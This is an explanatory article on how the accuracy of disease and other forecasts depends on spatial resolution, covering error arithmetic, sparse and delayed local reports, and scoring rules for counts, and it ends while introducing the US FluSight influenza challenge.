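# Forecasting at National, State and Municipal Level: How Accuracy Changes with Spatial Resolution

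## What spatial resolution means and why it changes accuracy

In forecasting, spatial resolution is the size of the area each forecast covers. A single forecast of next week's influenza admissions for the whole United States has a coarse resolution, separate forecasts for the fifty states have a finer one, and forecasts for individual counties or cities have a finer one still. Resolution affects accuracy in two opposing ways. Small areas have few events, so their numbers vary a lot from week to week by chance alone. Larger areas reduce this problem because they have more events, but their totals combine places whose numbers may rise and fall at different times.

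Forecasters of disease, armed conflict, population, tourism, crime and electricity demand all face this trade-off. Comparing their results requires knowing each forecast's target (the exact quantity, place and date it predicts) and its horizon (how far ahead it predicts). No general rule determines the best resolution. Yang, Olson and Shaman wrote in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City* (2016) that the ideal scale for monitoring and forecasting infectious disease "has been little explored".

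### National, state and local forecasts

A forecast can cover a whole country, a state or province, or a smaller area such as a county or municipality. Some forecasts use areas that have no government of their own, such as hospital catchments, postcode areas or grid squares.

"National", "state" and "municipal" describe a place's level in a hierarchy, not its size. Iceland is a country, but its population of about 400,000 is smaller than that of many American counties, so a national forecast there poses the same statistical problem as a forecast for a city. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) interviewed a senior Icelandic health official for *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, a study of how officials used COVID-19 forecasts. The official found international models hard to apply in Iceland, where case numbers were so small that they went up and down "like a sawtooth".

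The best reason to forecast at a particular level is that someone makes decisions at that level. The people Christen and colleagues interviewed wanted different things from a forecast. Staff of an international organisation only needed to report which regions had rising cases. Icelandic officials used projected hospital admissions to justify more intensive care beds. In Malawi, planners wanted to know which townships an outbreak would hit hardest so they could decide where to put treatment centres. In Madagascar, daily forecasts guided the deployment of ambulances.

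*Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* (Kim, Pasco and colleagues, 2026) points out that US officials often organise vaccine distribution, school closures and outreach below state level, while most forecasts stop at the state. Jeffrey Shaman, a disease modeller at Columbia University, also told Scientific American that interventions happen "at the municipal and county scale". Even so, *Enhancing local public health decision-making*, a study of 16 health officials and clinicians in one north-eastern metropolitan area, describes local uptake of influenza forecasts as low and attributes this partly to poor contact between modellers and users.

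The available data often determine a forecast's spatial resolution before anyone considers which decisions it will inform. Counts of cases, admissions and deaths are rarely available for small areas across the whole United States. Kim and colleagues therefore forecast the percentage of emergency department visits due to influenza, which is public for about 70% of Health Service Areas. These are groups of counties that the government treats as healthcare catchments. The Flu MetroCast Hub forecasts the same percentage. It publishes forecasts up to three weeks ahead for some states and metropolitan areas, according to the *Comparative guide to influenza modeling tools* (2026) from MADMC, a disease-modelling centre at the University of Minnesota.

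A percentage also makes areas comparable. Fifty admissions represent a rate ten times higher in a hospital that serves 100,000 people than in one that serves a million, but working out the population each hospital serves usually takes patient-level records, which privacy rules restrict. Agencies often suppress small counts or merge small areas for the same reason, since a published figure of two cases in a village may reveal who was ill. Local forecasting also costs more, because every additional area needs a data feed and someone to check it.

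### Four questions about accuracy

A forecast for an area can be direct, top-down or bottom-up. A direct forecast uses the area's own data. A top-down forecast starts from a forecast for a larger area and either applies that area's rate unchanged or divides its total among the parts. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, describes bottom-up forecasting as predicting each of the lowest-level series separately and adding up the results. OTexts' *Single level approaches*, from another textbook, groups top-down and bottom-up methods together because each starts from forecasts at only one level. When forecasters make direct forecasts at several levels, the forecasts for the parts seldom sum to the forecast for the whole until someone reconciles them.

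A pooled model is a single model trained on data from many areas together. It can still give each area its own forecast, because it takes that area's recent numbers as input.

Four questions about resolution follow, and writers on the subject often run them together:

1. Is a large area easier to forecast than a small one?
2. For a small area, does a direct forecast beat a top-down one?
3. For a large area, does a bottom-up forecast beat a direct one?
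4. For a small area, should the model learn from that area alone or from many?

Question 1 compares two targets. A forecast for Texas is checked against the outcome in Texas, and a forecast for Houston against the outcome in Houston, to see which came closer. Question 2 compares two ways of forecasting Houston. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that forecasts generally did worse in smaller jurisdictions, though it adds that some other disease forecasting systems had better skill at smaller scales. The title of the paper by Kim and colleagues states that local forecasts do better. Both can be true, because Houston may be harder to forecast than Texas even when a forecast from Houston's own data is more accurate for Houston than the Texas forecast applied there.

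### Why totals are easier to forecast

The effect behind question 1 can be derived by considering n areas of equal size, each with a forecast of L events for the coming week. Three things can make the actual number of events in an area differ from L.

Some surprises affect every area at once, such as a new virus strain or a cold spell. They cause a shared relative error c, with variance v_common. Other surprises affect only one area, such as an outbreak in a single school. They cause a relative error e_i in area i, with variance v_local. Even if the forecaster knew the true rate exactly, the number of events would still vary by chance. In a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than that because cases come in clusters. The factor k, the variance divided by the mean, measures this overdispersion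 and equals 1 for a Poisson count.

The outcome in area i is then L(1 + c + e_i) + u_i, where u_i is the chance part, with a variance of about kL. Adding up all n areas and subtracting the forecast total nL leaves the error of the total:

nLc + L(e_1 + … + e_n) + (u_1 + … + u_n)

If the errors are independent of one another, their variances add. The shared error is the same number n times over, so its variance grows with n². The local and chance errors partly cancel, so their variances grow only with n:

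n²L² v_common + nL² v_local + nkL

Dividing by the square of the expected total, (nL)², gives the squared relative error:

**k/(nL) + v_local/n + v_common**

As n grows, the chance term and the local term shrink towards zero. The shared term does not depend on n, so adding more areas cannot reduce the error below the level set by that term.

All of this assumes that local errors are independent, but those of neighbouring areas tend to be correlated because infections and commuters cross boundaries. If the local errors of any two areas have a correlation of r, the local term becomes v_local(1 − r)/n + r·v_local. The second part does not shrink as n grows, so it is in effect part of the floor. Clustering can also break the assumption that k is constant. Where the variance of a count rises with the square of its mean, as in many epidemics, part of the chance error behaves like local error and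 persists however many cases an area has.

The chance term alone already produces large differences. At 20 cases per 100,000 people a week, with k = 1, the noise as a percentage of the expected count is 1 divided by the square root of that count:

| Population | Expected cases a week | Poisson noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5 million | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 500,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 50% |

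Even a perfect model of the town of 20,000 would typically be off by 50%. With k = 4, every percentage in the last column doubles.

Suppose, for illustration, that model error adds a shared error of 10% and a local error of 15% in each area of 500,000 people. The formula then gives a total error of 20.6% for one area, 11.5% for a state made of ten areas, and 10.2% for a country made of a hundred. Going from one area to ten nearly halves the error, but going from ten to a hundred reduces it by only 1.3 percentage points.

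Electricity demand is an unusually clean test because meters record every household. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, derived an error curve of the same shape, with one part that falls as the load grows and one that stays constant. They then drew random groups of between one and roughly 100,000 residential customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, and forecast each group's demand. They measured error as the root mean squared error in per cent of mean load. For forecasts of the whole next day, the best-fitting curve was √(3562/W + 41.9), where W is the group's mean hourly consumption in kilowatt-hours. This gives an error of 60% at 1 kWh (about one home), 8.8% at 100 kWh and 6.5% at 10,000 kWh, which is barely above the curve's lower limit of 6.47%.

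The floor also rose with the forecast horizon. With the same method, it was 1.28% one hour ahead, 5.30% at two hours and 10.94% at four. Better methods lowered the floor, from 2.13% to 1.19% among the simple statistical models tested an hour ahead, but barely changed the part of the error that depends on group size. A better model therefore helps mainly with large aggregates. For very small groups, Sevlian and Rajagopal suspect that most methods only fit noise.

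There are two reasons for caution in applying this result to states and towns. We cannot tell from their data whether the floor comes from unexpected changes in use shared by many customers or from a systematic misfit between the model and the average daily pattern of use, because either would produce it. The customers in each group were also drawn at random from a wide territory, whereas real neighbours share weather and habits, so their errors should cancel less readily.

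Crime forecasts show the effect of the chance term. Gorr and Olligschlaeger (2002), in *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, forecast five types of offence and emergency call one month ahead in the six police precincts of Pittsburgh, over 36 months. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was about 20% where a precinct averaged 30 or more incidents of a type per month, and it rose steeply below 30. Poisson noise around a mean of 30 would by itself cause an average miss of about 15%, so chance accounts for much of that 20%. In a regression on the errors, neither the precinct nor the strength of trend and season had a significant effect once the average count was included. Gorr and Olligschlaeger had hoped to map much smaller areas and started with grid cells 1,500 feet wide, but had to enlarge them to 4,000 feet, about ten city blocks, before the counts could support a model.

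For respiratory disease, White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, scored the series themselves rather than models' forecasts, from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a perfectly regular wave. Daily reports of COVID-19 admissions in the 2022–2023 season scored 10% in Idaho and 30% for the United States. They attribute the rise to a better ratio of signal to noise in larger populations, not to any difference in how disease spreads at different scales. Two other results fit that explanation. Summing the reports over longer periods also raised the score, and the link between score and population was weaker when the series was a percentage of emergency visits. But the measure is sensitive to the reporting interval. With weekly instead of daily data, the link with population was significant in only one of four combinations of disease and season.

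### What a state average hides

A town may not resemble its state, so the state's forecast is not always the best one for the town, even though local data are noisier. Kim and colleagues compared influenza in 173 Health Service Areas with influenza in the surrounding states. On average the local peaks resembled the state's, but some came more than five weeks earlier or later, and some differed in height by a factor of up to 2.8 in either direction.

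A town's own data give a better estimate of its rate than the state's data only when the two rates differ by more than roughly the noise in the town's estimate. Suppose the town of 20,000 has a steady rate of 4 cases a week. An average of the last four weeks draws on 16 cases, so its noise is 1/√16, or 25%. The state of 5 million has 4,000 cases over the same four weeks, so its rate is known to within 1.6%, and almost all the error in applying that rate to the town comes from the difference between the two places. The state's rate is therefore the better estimate for the town unless the two differ by more than about 25%. A metropolitan area with 100 cases a week has 400 cases over four weeks, which lowers both the noise and the break-even difference to about 5%.

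In general, the break-even difference is √(k/(mL)), where m is the number of weeks in the average. Overdispersion with k = 4 would double it, to 50% for the town and 10% for the metropolitan area. A longer average would reduce it. With k = 1, averaging over a full year at 4 cases a week lowers the town's break-even difference to 7%. But a longer average helps only while the rate is steady, and during an epidemic last spring's cases are a poor predictor of next week's.

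The choice of rate also matters more for the metropolitan area than for the town. Whichever rate the forecaster uses, next week's count will vary by chance, by 50% in the town and 10% in the metropolitan area. If the town differs from the state by 10%, its total error is about 51% with the state's rate and 56% with its own, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If the metropolitan area differs from the state by 30%, its total error is 32% with the state's rate and 11% with its own. The state itself is easier to forecast, with an error of only 3.5%, but its forecast is still the wrong one for the metropolitan area.

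Kim and colleagues applied state forecasts to local areas unchanged, but they acknowledge that officials might instead adjust the level to recent local data and keep only the state's trend. This would remove a constant gap of 30%, but it wouldn't help a city whose epidemic peaks five weeks before the state's. The study also excluded areas with fewer than 250,000 people as too noisy, and those are the areas where the arithmetic gives state forecasts their greatest advantage over local ones.

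### Borrowing from other areas and adding up the parts

The town can average its own rate with the state's, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If towns typically differ from the state by 25%, and the town's own estimate also has 25% noise, equal weights are best and the error of the estimated rate falls to about 18%. Pooled models apply the same idea to features the areas share, such as the shape of the season or how fast outbreaks grow.

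Gorr and Olligschlaeger forecast crime by precinct, estimating its seasonal pattern either separately for each precinct or once for the whole city. Separate estimates can capture the difference between a shopping district and a residential one, but each is based on little data. The precinct forecasts were significantly more accurate with the city-wide estimates.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) that, for any set of series, some single pooled model can reproduce the forecasts of a collection of separate models. Pooling therefore need not force one pattern on every place. They also showed why it helps when data are short. Separate five-parameter models for a hundred towns need 500 parameters, each fitted to one town's history, whereas a pooled model's complexity stays the same however many towns are added. However,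 training may not find a suitable pooled model, and a model that learns mostly from large cities may forecast poorly for villages. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) describes an intermediate approach that trains pooled models on groups of similar series.

The benefit of bottom-up forecasting, the subject of question 3, depends on the parts behaving differently. If the method is "same as last week", the state forecasts add up to exactly the national forecast. Suppose instead that the method extends the latest trend, and that cases in one region double from 250 to 500 while cases in another halve from 1,000 to 500. The total has dropped by 20%, from 1,250 to 1,000, so the direct forecast is 800. The regional forecasts are 1,000 and 250, which add up to 1,250. If both regional trends continue, the bottom-up forecast is right and the direct one is 36% too low.

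Local models risk fitting noise. A trend estimated from a handful of local cases may be pure chance, and a method that multiplies last week's growth can turn a few extra cases into a large error. Independent errors of this kind partly cancel when the local forecasts are added together, but a bias common to all the local models remains, for the same reason that the shared term remains in the error formula.

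### Where the boundaries run

People draw the boundaries of these areas, and the same events give different statistics when the boundaries change. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, from a reference work for geographic information science, distinguishes a change of scale, such as moving from counties to the states that contain them, from a change of zoning, where the number of areas stays the same but their shapes differ.

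*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) illustrates the problem with data from Washington, D.C., where 69% of residents were non-white. The figure was 72% when calculated by census tract and 56% by ZIP code area, although the residents were the same.

Changing the spatial units distorts relationships between variables more than it distorts averages, which matters for any model that predicts from local characteristics. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, correlated population density with the 2020 Democratic vote within each American state, using about seven kinds of area. The correlations ranged from almost perfectly negative in Idaho's congressional districts to almost perfectly positive in Minnesota's. Idaho's correlation was almost bound to be extreme because the state has only two such districts, but results also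 varied widely between states when the units were counties. In simulations, moving a grid by one cell sometimes changed a regression estimate.

Moving a boundary changes the expected count in each area and how much the areas differ, which in turn changes the point at which local and state data give equally accurate forecasts. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing units for a substantive reason. For a forecast, that would normally mean using the area that a decision covers. Where no such area exists, they suggest repeating the analysis with several sets of boundaries, because agreement with a single alternative map proved to be weak evidence that the results didn't depend on the boundaries.

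## Sparse local reports and the scoring of forecasts

Calculations of chance error assume that every event was counted correctly and on time. Local offices' counts are often both wrong and late, yet forecasters use them to train the model, to set the forecast's starting level and trend, and to score the forecast once the week is over.

Sparse counts, even when they are correct, make it harder to train a model, set the starting point of its forecast and score the result. A town with 4 cases a week may have had only a few real outbreaks, so a model has little data from which to learn how they grow. Chance also distorts both the latest counts, from which the forecast starts, and the later counts used to score it.

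### Late and revised reports

Brazilian doctors are supposed to report dengue within seven days, but health offices in Rio de Janeiro received fewer than half the reports within one week, fewer than three quarters within four weeks and no more than 90% within nine, as Bastos, Economou and colleagues noted in *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (2019). The counts available in mid-April 2012 therefore made dengue seem to be declining in the middle of an outbreak. A more recent study, *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, gives the same nine-week figure. Reports of chikungunya, another mosquito-borne disease, were also slow in Rio. According to *Faster indicators of chikungunya incidence using Google searches*, 26% of the cases that doctors had reported were still missing from the system after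 four weeks, and 13% after eight.

In Thailand, dengue reports passed from hospitals through district and provincial offices to the national centre, and in 2014 this took from 1 to 50 weeks. Because of these delays, *Challenges in Real-Time Prediction of Infectious Disease* left out about the last three months of data, so a forecast for next month had to predict four months past the last data used.

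Large areas have delays too. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, compared early and final COVID-19 figures for American states. In Massachusetts, the figures available after one day typically differed from the final ones by a factor of about 13, although more than 90% of cases were reported within a week. Figures from insurance claims for 1 August 2021 took over 180 days to stabilise in most states. Some cities report quickly, though, and *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* gives a median delay of two days for spring 2020. The difficulty at fine scale is that each office has its own delay. Bastos and colleagues found that delays varied considerably among the 22 health regions of a single Brazilian state, Paraná. A model that uses one delay for all of them will underestimate cases in the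 regions that report slowly.

Forecasters usually train models on older weeks with complete counts, then start forecasts from recent weeks with incomplete counts. The missing reports look like a fall in cases. In Australia, reported COVID-19 cases seemed to drop between 25 and 30 June 2020. The forecast of 8 July continued that decline with an unusually narrow 50% interval, and the forecast was too low for every later day, including days that had already passed when the team made it. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* attributes this to the apparent drop, even though the team had corrected the counts for reporting delays.

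These corrections, called nowcasts, can also work well. In Paraná in 2017, the official counts of severe respiratory infections for the latest two weeks were 59 and 29, both below the epidemic threshold of 64.6. Bastos and colleagues' nowcast exceeded the threshold two weeks before the official counts did. Tang and colleagues' method reduced the error of the one-day figures in Massachusetts to about 13%.

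### Backlogs, gaps and single offices

When an office clears a backlog, it can add weeks of old cases to one day's count. Texas Public Radio (2020) reported that San Antonio recorded 5,501 COVID-19 cases on 16 July 2020, of which only 691 were new. A forecast that started from that day's total would have begun at about eight times the real level, and a model trained on the series would have learned from a false jump. A forecast of exactly 691 cases would have had an error of 4,810, about the same total as missing by 100 cases a day for 48 days.

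Officials can move old cases back to their proper dates, but other records may still show them on the day they were reported. Harris County, which includes most of Houston, added 13,875 cases on 22 September 2020, and 13,110 of them were more than 28 days old. The county back-dated them, while KPRC 2 (2020), a local television station, kept the spike in its chart. The same forecast could therefore score well against one record and badly against the other. The national record that evaluators used to score American forecasts of COVID-19 deaths mixed the two practices. According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the compilers tried to redistribute large backlogs when they knew the true dates, but some anomalies stayed in the final data.

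Back-dating also changes recorded outcomes long after the event. In summer 2022 Austin Public Health added 5,878 cases and 138 deaths to its record. The added deaths, of which 14 dated from 2020 and 99 from 2021, raised the area's death toll by almost 9%.

A single laboratory or clerk can distort a town's case counts. In August 2020, one Miami laboratory delivered around 14,000 test results at once, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas officials blame coding errors and a system update* (2020). Earlier that summer, a reporting glitch made Pecos County, a rural Texas county of about 15,000 people, appear to gain 92 cases overnight, The Texas Tribune reported. An extra 92 cases would hardly change a state total, but relative to population, the jump was equivalent to nearly 29,000 cases in Harris County.

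*Environmental scan of COVID-19 infection dashboards in the Florida public school system* points out that the Citrus County school system stopped publishing COVID-19 cases after late October 2021, so nobody can use its figures to train or score a model of the omicron wave. *Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard* describes counties that reported few or no cases at weekends and then high numbers on Monday or Tuesday. Weekly totals remove that pattern but not corrections, which may even produce negative counts. *Monitoring the West Nile virus outbreaks in Italy using open access data* had to mark 23 weekly provincial values and 9 regional ones as missing. Italy has about five times as many provinces as regions, though, so the higher provincial count doesn't show that a typical province keeps worse records.

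Evaluators vary widely in how much data they remove. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* flagged about 3% of its weekly observations as containing an outlier and got much the same results without them. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) removed 13% of the observations for 32 European locations, mostly whole countries.

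### Hidden and reconstructed counts

In its COVID-19 data for individual hospitals, HHS, the US health department, replaced sums and averages below 4 with −999,999. If a hospital's true average were 4 admissions a week, with Poisson variation, the rule would hide 43% of its weeks. A modeller would estimate an average of 5.4 after dropping those weeks, or 3.0 after setting them to zero. If the latest week is hidden, the forecast has no exact starting point. Scores computed from the visible weeks cover only the hospital's busier weeks.

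Some fine-scale series are estimated from coarser records. *A Dataset of Dengue Hospitalizations in Brazil (1999 to 2021)* (2026) provides weekly series for 5,028 municipalities, but its source data are monthly. The researchers interpolated a smooth curve through the monthly counts, kept each month's total unchanged, and checked the method against real weekly data from São Paulo state. The interpolated series lack the chance variation of real weekly counts, so they are easier to forecast. Interpolation can also leak future information into the series, because each week's value depends partly on the next month's count.

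### Scores for a single number

Let y be the outcome and f the forecast. The mean absolute error and the mean absolute percentage error are:

**MAE = average of |y − f|**

**MAPE = average of 100 × |y − f| / y**

The forecast with the lowest expected mean absolute error (MAE) is the median of the possible outcomes. For a Poisson count with a mean below 0.69, the median is zero. In a town that averages 0.1 cases a week, a forecaster who gives the true mean has an expected MAE of 0.18, while one who always forecasts zero has an expected MAE of 0.10. Choosing local forecasts by MAE can also make a bottom-up total far too low. A hundred towns that average 0.5 cases a week have about 50 cases a week in total, but the forecasts with the lowest expected MAE for each town add up to zero.

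MAPE is undefined when the outcome is zero, which happens in 1.8% of weeks at a mean of 4 and in 90% of weeks at a mean of 0.1. Leaving out those weeks still favors forecasts that are too low, because the same miss is a larger percentage of a smaller outcome. At a mean of 4 the median is also 4, but a forecaster who always says 3 has a MAPE of 46% in the remaining weeks, compared with 56% for one who always says 4. *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) cites a broader argument by Stephan Kolassa that measures like MAPE are unsuitable for counts and that evaluators should score the whole predicted distribution.

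### Scores for a distribution

A probabilistic forecast gives every possible count a probability. A score for such forecasts is proper if forecasters can expect their best result by stating what they really believe. Czado, Gneiting and Held examined proper scores for counts in *Predictive model assessment for count data* (2009), and *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) applies two of them to numbers of earthquakes. One is the logarithmic score, here with its sign set so that lower is better:

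**Log score = −ln(p_y)**

Only p_y, the probability given to the count that occurred, affects this score. The penalty is infinite if that probability was zero, as when a forecaster is certain there will be no cases and one is reported. FluSight, the US government's influenza forecasting challenge, limited the penalty to 10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) that such a limit makes the score improper.

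The other is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for counts is a sum over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

**CRPS = Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])²**

F(k) is the forecast probability of k cases or fewer, and 1[y ≤ k] equals 1 if the outcome y was k or fewer and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes the CRPS as less sensitive to extreme observations than some other scores.

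The log score and the CRPS can rank forecasts differently when both forecasts miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compared a forecast with a mean of 60 and a wide spread with a narrower one whose mean was 80. When 190 cases occurred, the wide forecast had the better log score because it had given 190 a slightly higher probability, but the narrower one had the better weighted interval score (WIS), which is closely related to the CRPS, because it was closer to 190. The closer forecast is probably more useful to a hospital that must prepare beds.

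Evaluators use the WIS when forecasters supply a median m and several prediction intervals instead of a full distribution. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, the interval score is:

**IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of y outside the interval)**

The distance is zero if y falls inside. With K intervals, the WIS combines these scores with the error of the median:

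**WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_α_k] / (K + ½)**

A forecast for a town might have a mean and median of 4, a 50% interval from 3 to 5 and a 95% interval from 1 to 8. If 4 cases occur, the weighted interval score (WIS) is 0.27, which comes entirely from the width of the intervals. If 10 cases occur, the WIS is 4.27.

Relative WIS compares models that didn't all forecast the same weeks and places. For each pair of models, the evaluator divides one average WIS by the other, using only the forecasts that both made. A model's relative skill θ is the geometric mean of its ratios, a definition that *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, also uses. To set the baseline at 1, the evaluator then divides by the baseline's own value:

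**Relative WIS = θ_model / θ_baseline**

This fails in places so quiet that a model's average WIS is zero, because the ratios then require division by zero.

Prediction interval coverage is the simplest measure:

**Coverage = outcomes inside the interval / all outcomes**

Counts are whole numbers, so even a perfect forecast usually can't have exactly the stated coverage. At a mean of 4, the 50% interval in the example contains 55% of outcomes and the 95% interval contains 96%. At a mean of 0.1, the 50% interval runs from 0 to 0 and contains 90% of outcomes. A forecaster who always predicts zero with zero-width intervals also gets 90% coverage at every level at this mean, which looks nearly right for a 95% interval. If evaluators compute coverage over all locations together, as *EpiFlow* does for each date, many towns with low counts can hide poor coverage in the cities.

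Calibration plots have a related problem. They show F(y), the forecast probability of a count no higher than the one that occurred. Over many good forecasts, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, but with small counts only a few values are possible. Czado, Gneiting and Held correct for this by spreading each outcome over the whole step from F(y − 1) to F(y), and *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015) recommends this correction for low counts. It requires the full forecast distribution. Bracher and colleagues know of no standard correction for forecasts reported only as quantiles, so when an outcome equals a quantile, they split it between the neighbouring bars of the plot.

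### Perfect forecasts in large and small places

If a forecaster knows the true rate everywhere, only Poisson variation remains, and the expected CRPS is half the average absolute difference between two independent outcomes. Bosse and colleagues approximate this as σ/√π, where σ is the standard deviation, equal to the square root of the mean for a Poisson count. The table shows the expected CRPS on the original scale, as a share of the mean, and after two transformations of the counts.

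| Mean cases a week | Expected CRPS | CRPS divided by the mean | CRPS of √y | CRPS of ln(y + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56 | 0.56% | 0.28 | 0.0056 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 5.6% | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 28% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 91% | 0.088 | 0.062 |

The smallest place has the best score on the original scale but the worst after division by the mean. The forecaster is equally good everywhere, so neither column measures skill. Raw CRPS or WIS differs between national and municipal forecasts mostly because towns have fewer cases than countries.

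Averaging over unequal areas has a similar effect. In the European data, Bosse and colleagues found that the WIS of two-week-ahead case forecasts was roughly proportional to the predicted count raised to the power of 0.88. At that rate, an area with 10,000 expected cases has a score about 430 times that of an area with 10. Improving the large area's score by 1% then lowers the total about as much as perfect forecasts in four of the small areas.

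Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although MAPE treats the two alike. The weighting is sensible for judging forecasts by how many lives are at stake, but it is a poor guide to whether a method works in small places. Bosse and colleagues object that it also gives little weight to a missed upturn while counts are still low. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which ranks forecasting systems on numerical questions with different units, avoids the problem by comparing systems within each question rather than averaging raw WIS across questions.

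### When most weeks are zero

When a town averages 0.1 cases a week, a forecaster who always predicts zero has an expected CRPS of 0.100. A forecaster who knows the true distribution scores 0.091, only 9% lower. One who believes the rate is twice its true level scores 0.0985, which is still better than always predicting zero. Chance can easily hide such small differences. With one town's data, it would take about 150 weeks for the average gap between knowing the true distribution and always predicting zero to reach twice its standard error.

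The WIS is a poor approximation to the CRPS here. Only the top three of the 23 quantiles that Bracher and colleagues describe are above zero in the perfect forecast, which has an expected WIS of 0.083. With the seven quantiles that American teams submitted for COVID-19 cases, the expected WIS is 0.080. The apparent gain over "always zero" grows from 9% under the CRPS to 17% with 23 quantiles and 20% with seven, only because of the organisers' choice of quantiles. Forecasts of conflict deaths on a fine grid contain even more zeros.

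### Remedies and their costs

Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts on the log scale as well as on the original counts. The evaluator replaces the outcome y with ln(y + a), transforms the forecast in the same way, and then computes the CRPS or WIS. The small constant a is needed because zero has no logarithm. The resulting score measures relative error and, in an epidemic, how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate. Taking the logarithm of the score instead would make it improper.

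For the perfect Poisson forecasts in the table, scores on the log scale depend heavily on the number of cases. The town with 4 cases scores 43 times worse than the area with 10,000. Scores on the square-root scale are much more even. But real epidemic counts vary more than Poisson counts. In the European data, typical scores for predicted counts of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of about 2 on the log scale and more than 10 on the square-root scale. Logarithms are therefore the better choice for large epidemic counts, but they can exaggerate errors in small places, where Poisson noise dominates.

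The choice of a, the constant added to each count before taking the logarithm, also matters. With a = 1, the step from no cases to one counts as a doubling. With a = 0.001, it counts as much as the step from 100 cases to 100,000, and Bosse and colleagues found that the smallest locations then had the most weight. A very large a brings back the weighting of the untransformed counts. Intervals that include zero can also become extremely wide on the log scale. In the European data, switching to logarithms with a = 1 left the combined forecast of all teams in first place but changed the order of the other models.

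Scoring rates per person is simpler and preserves the propriety of a score, because the population figure doesn't depend on the forecast. However, one extra case in a town of 20,000 raises the rate by 5 per 100,000. At 20 cases per 100,000 a week, the perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is 5.5 per 100,000 in that town and 0.11 in a country of 50 million. An unweighted average of such scores mostly measures noise in small towns.

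Scoring forecasts relative to a baseline removes the units, but it doesn't make good scores equally easy to achieve in large and small areas. Suppose the true rate grows by 20% in a week, the baseline is last week's count, and a perfect forecaster knows the new rate. The perfect forecaster's CRPS is about 0.03 times the baseline's where last week's mean was 10,000, 0.29 times where it was 100, and 0.5 times where it was 4. Where the mean was 4, random variation is so large that knowing about the growth hardly helps. A better relative score in a large area may therefore reflect more room for improvement over the baseline rather than more skill.

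Evaluators can group areas by population and score each group separately, as *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* did with counties. This keeps large places from dominating the results for small ones, but each group has fewer areas, and the results depend on the population cutoffs. Population also doesn't always show how sparse the reports are, since a large city may have almost no cases between epidemics.

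The most drastic remedy is to exclude sparse areas. *Climate and dengue synchronization in southern Brazil* (2026) kept only municipalities with more than 20,000 inhabitants and more than 1,000 dengue cases between 2010 and 2024, an average of about 1.3 a week. This reduces noise, but the findings apply only to fairly large places with many past dengue cases. In a test of forecasts, such a case threshold would also rely on hindsight, because nobody in 2015 could have known which towns would pass it by 2024.

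## Influenza in the United States: nation, regions and states

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight since 2013. Teams from universities, companies and government submit forecasts every week of the season, and CDC scores them against the reported figures. At first the teams forecast only for the whole country and ten regions, each a group of states. CDC added individual states in the 2017/18 season. Osthus and Moran (2019) explain in *Multiscale Influenza Forecasting* that the national and regional forecasts had given state and local health officials only a coarse picture, and that states are closer to the level at which officials plan a response. According to CDC, forecasters and state epidemiologists also began meeting regularly through FluSight in 2017.

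FluSight no longer uses the ten regions. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives national and state forecasts of the number of new hospital patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza in the current week and each of the next two. In early December 2026, 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts. A second target is the share of emergency department visits that end in an influenza diagnosis, which CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) covers at the same two levels. Forecasts for metropolitan areas and neighbourhoods come from other projects.

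The clearest comparison between levels comes from the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, when FluSight used a different measure.

### Fewer patients, noisier percentages

That measure came from ILINet, a network of more than 2,000 healthcare providers who report each week how many patients they saw and how many had an influenza-like illness (ILI). ILI is defined as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) and a cough or sore throat, with no known cause other than influenza. The ILI percentage is the share of all patients who have ILI. It includes some patients who don't have influenza, since other viruses cause the same symptoms. For a region or the nation, CDC averages the state percentages, weighting each state by its population.

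Teams had to forecast the ILI percentage one to four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, and the week and height of the peak.

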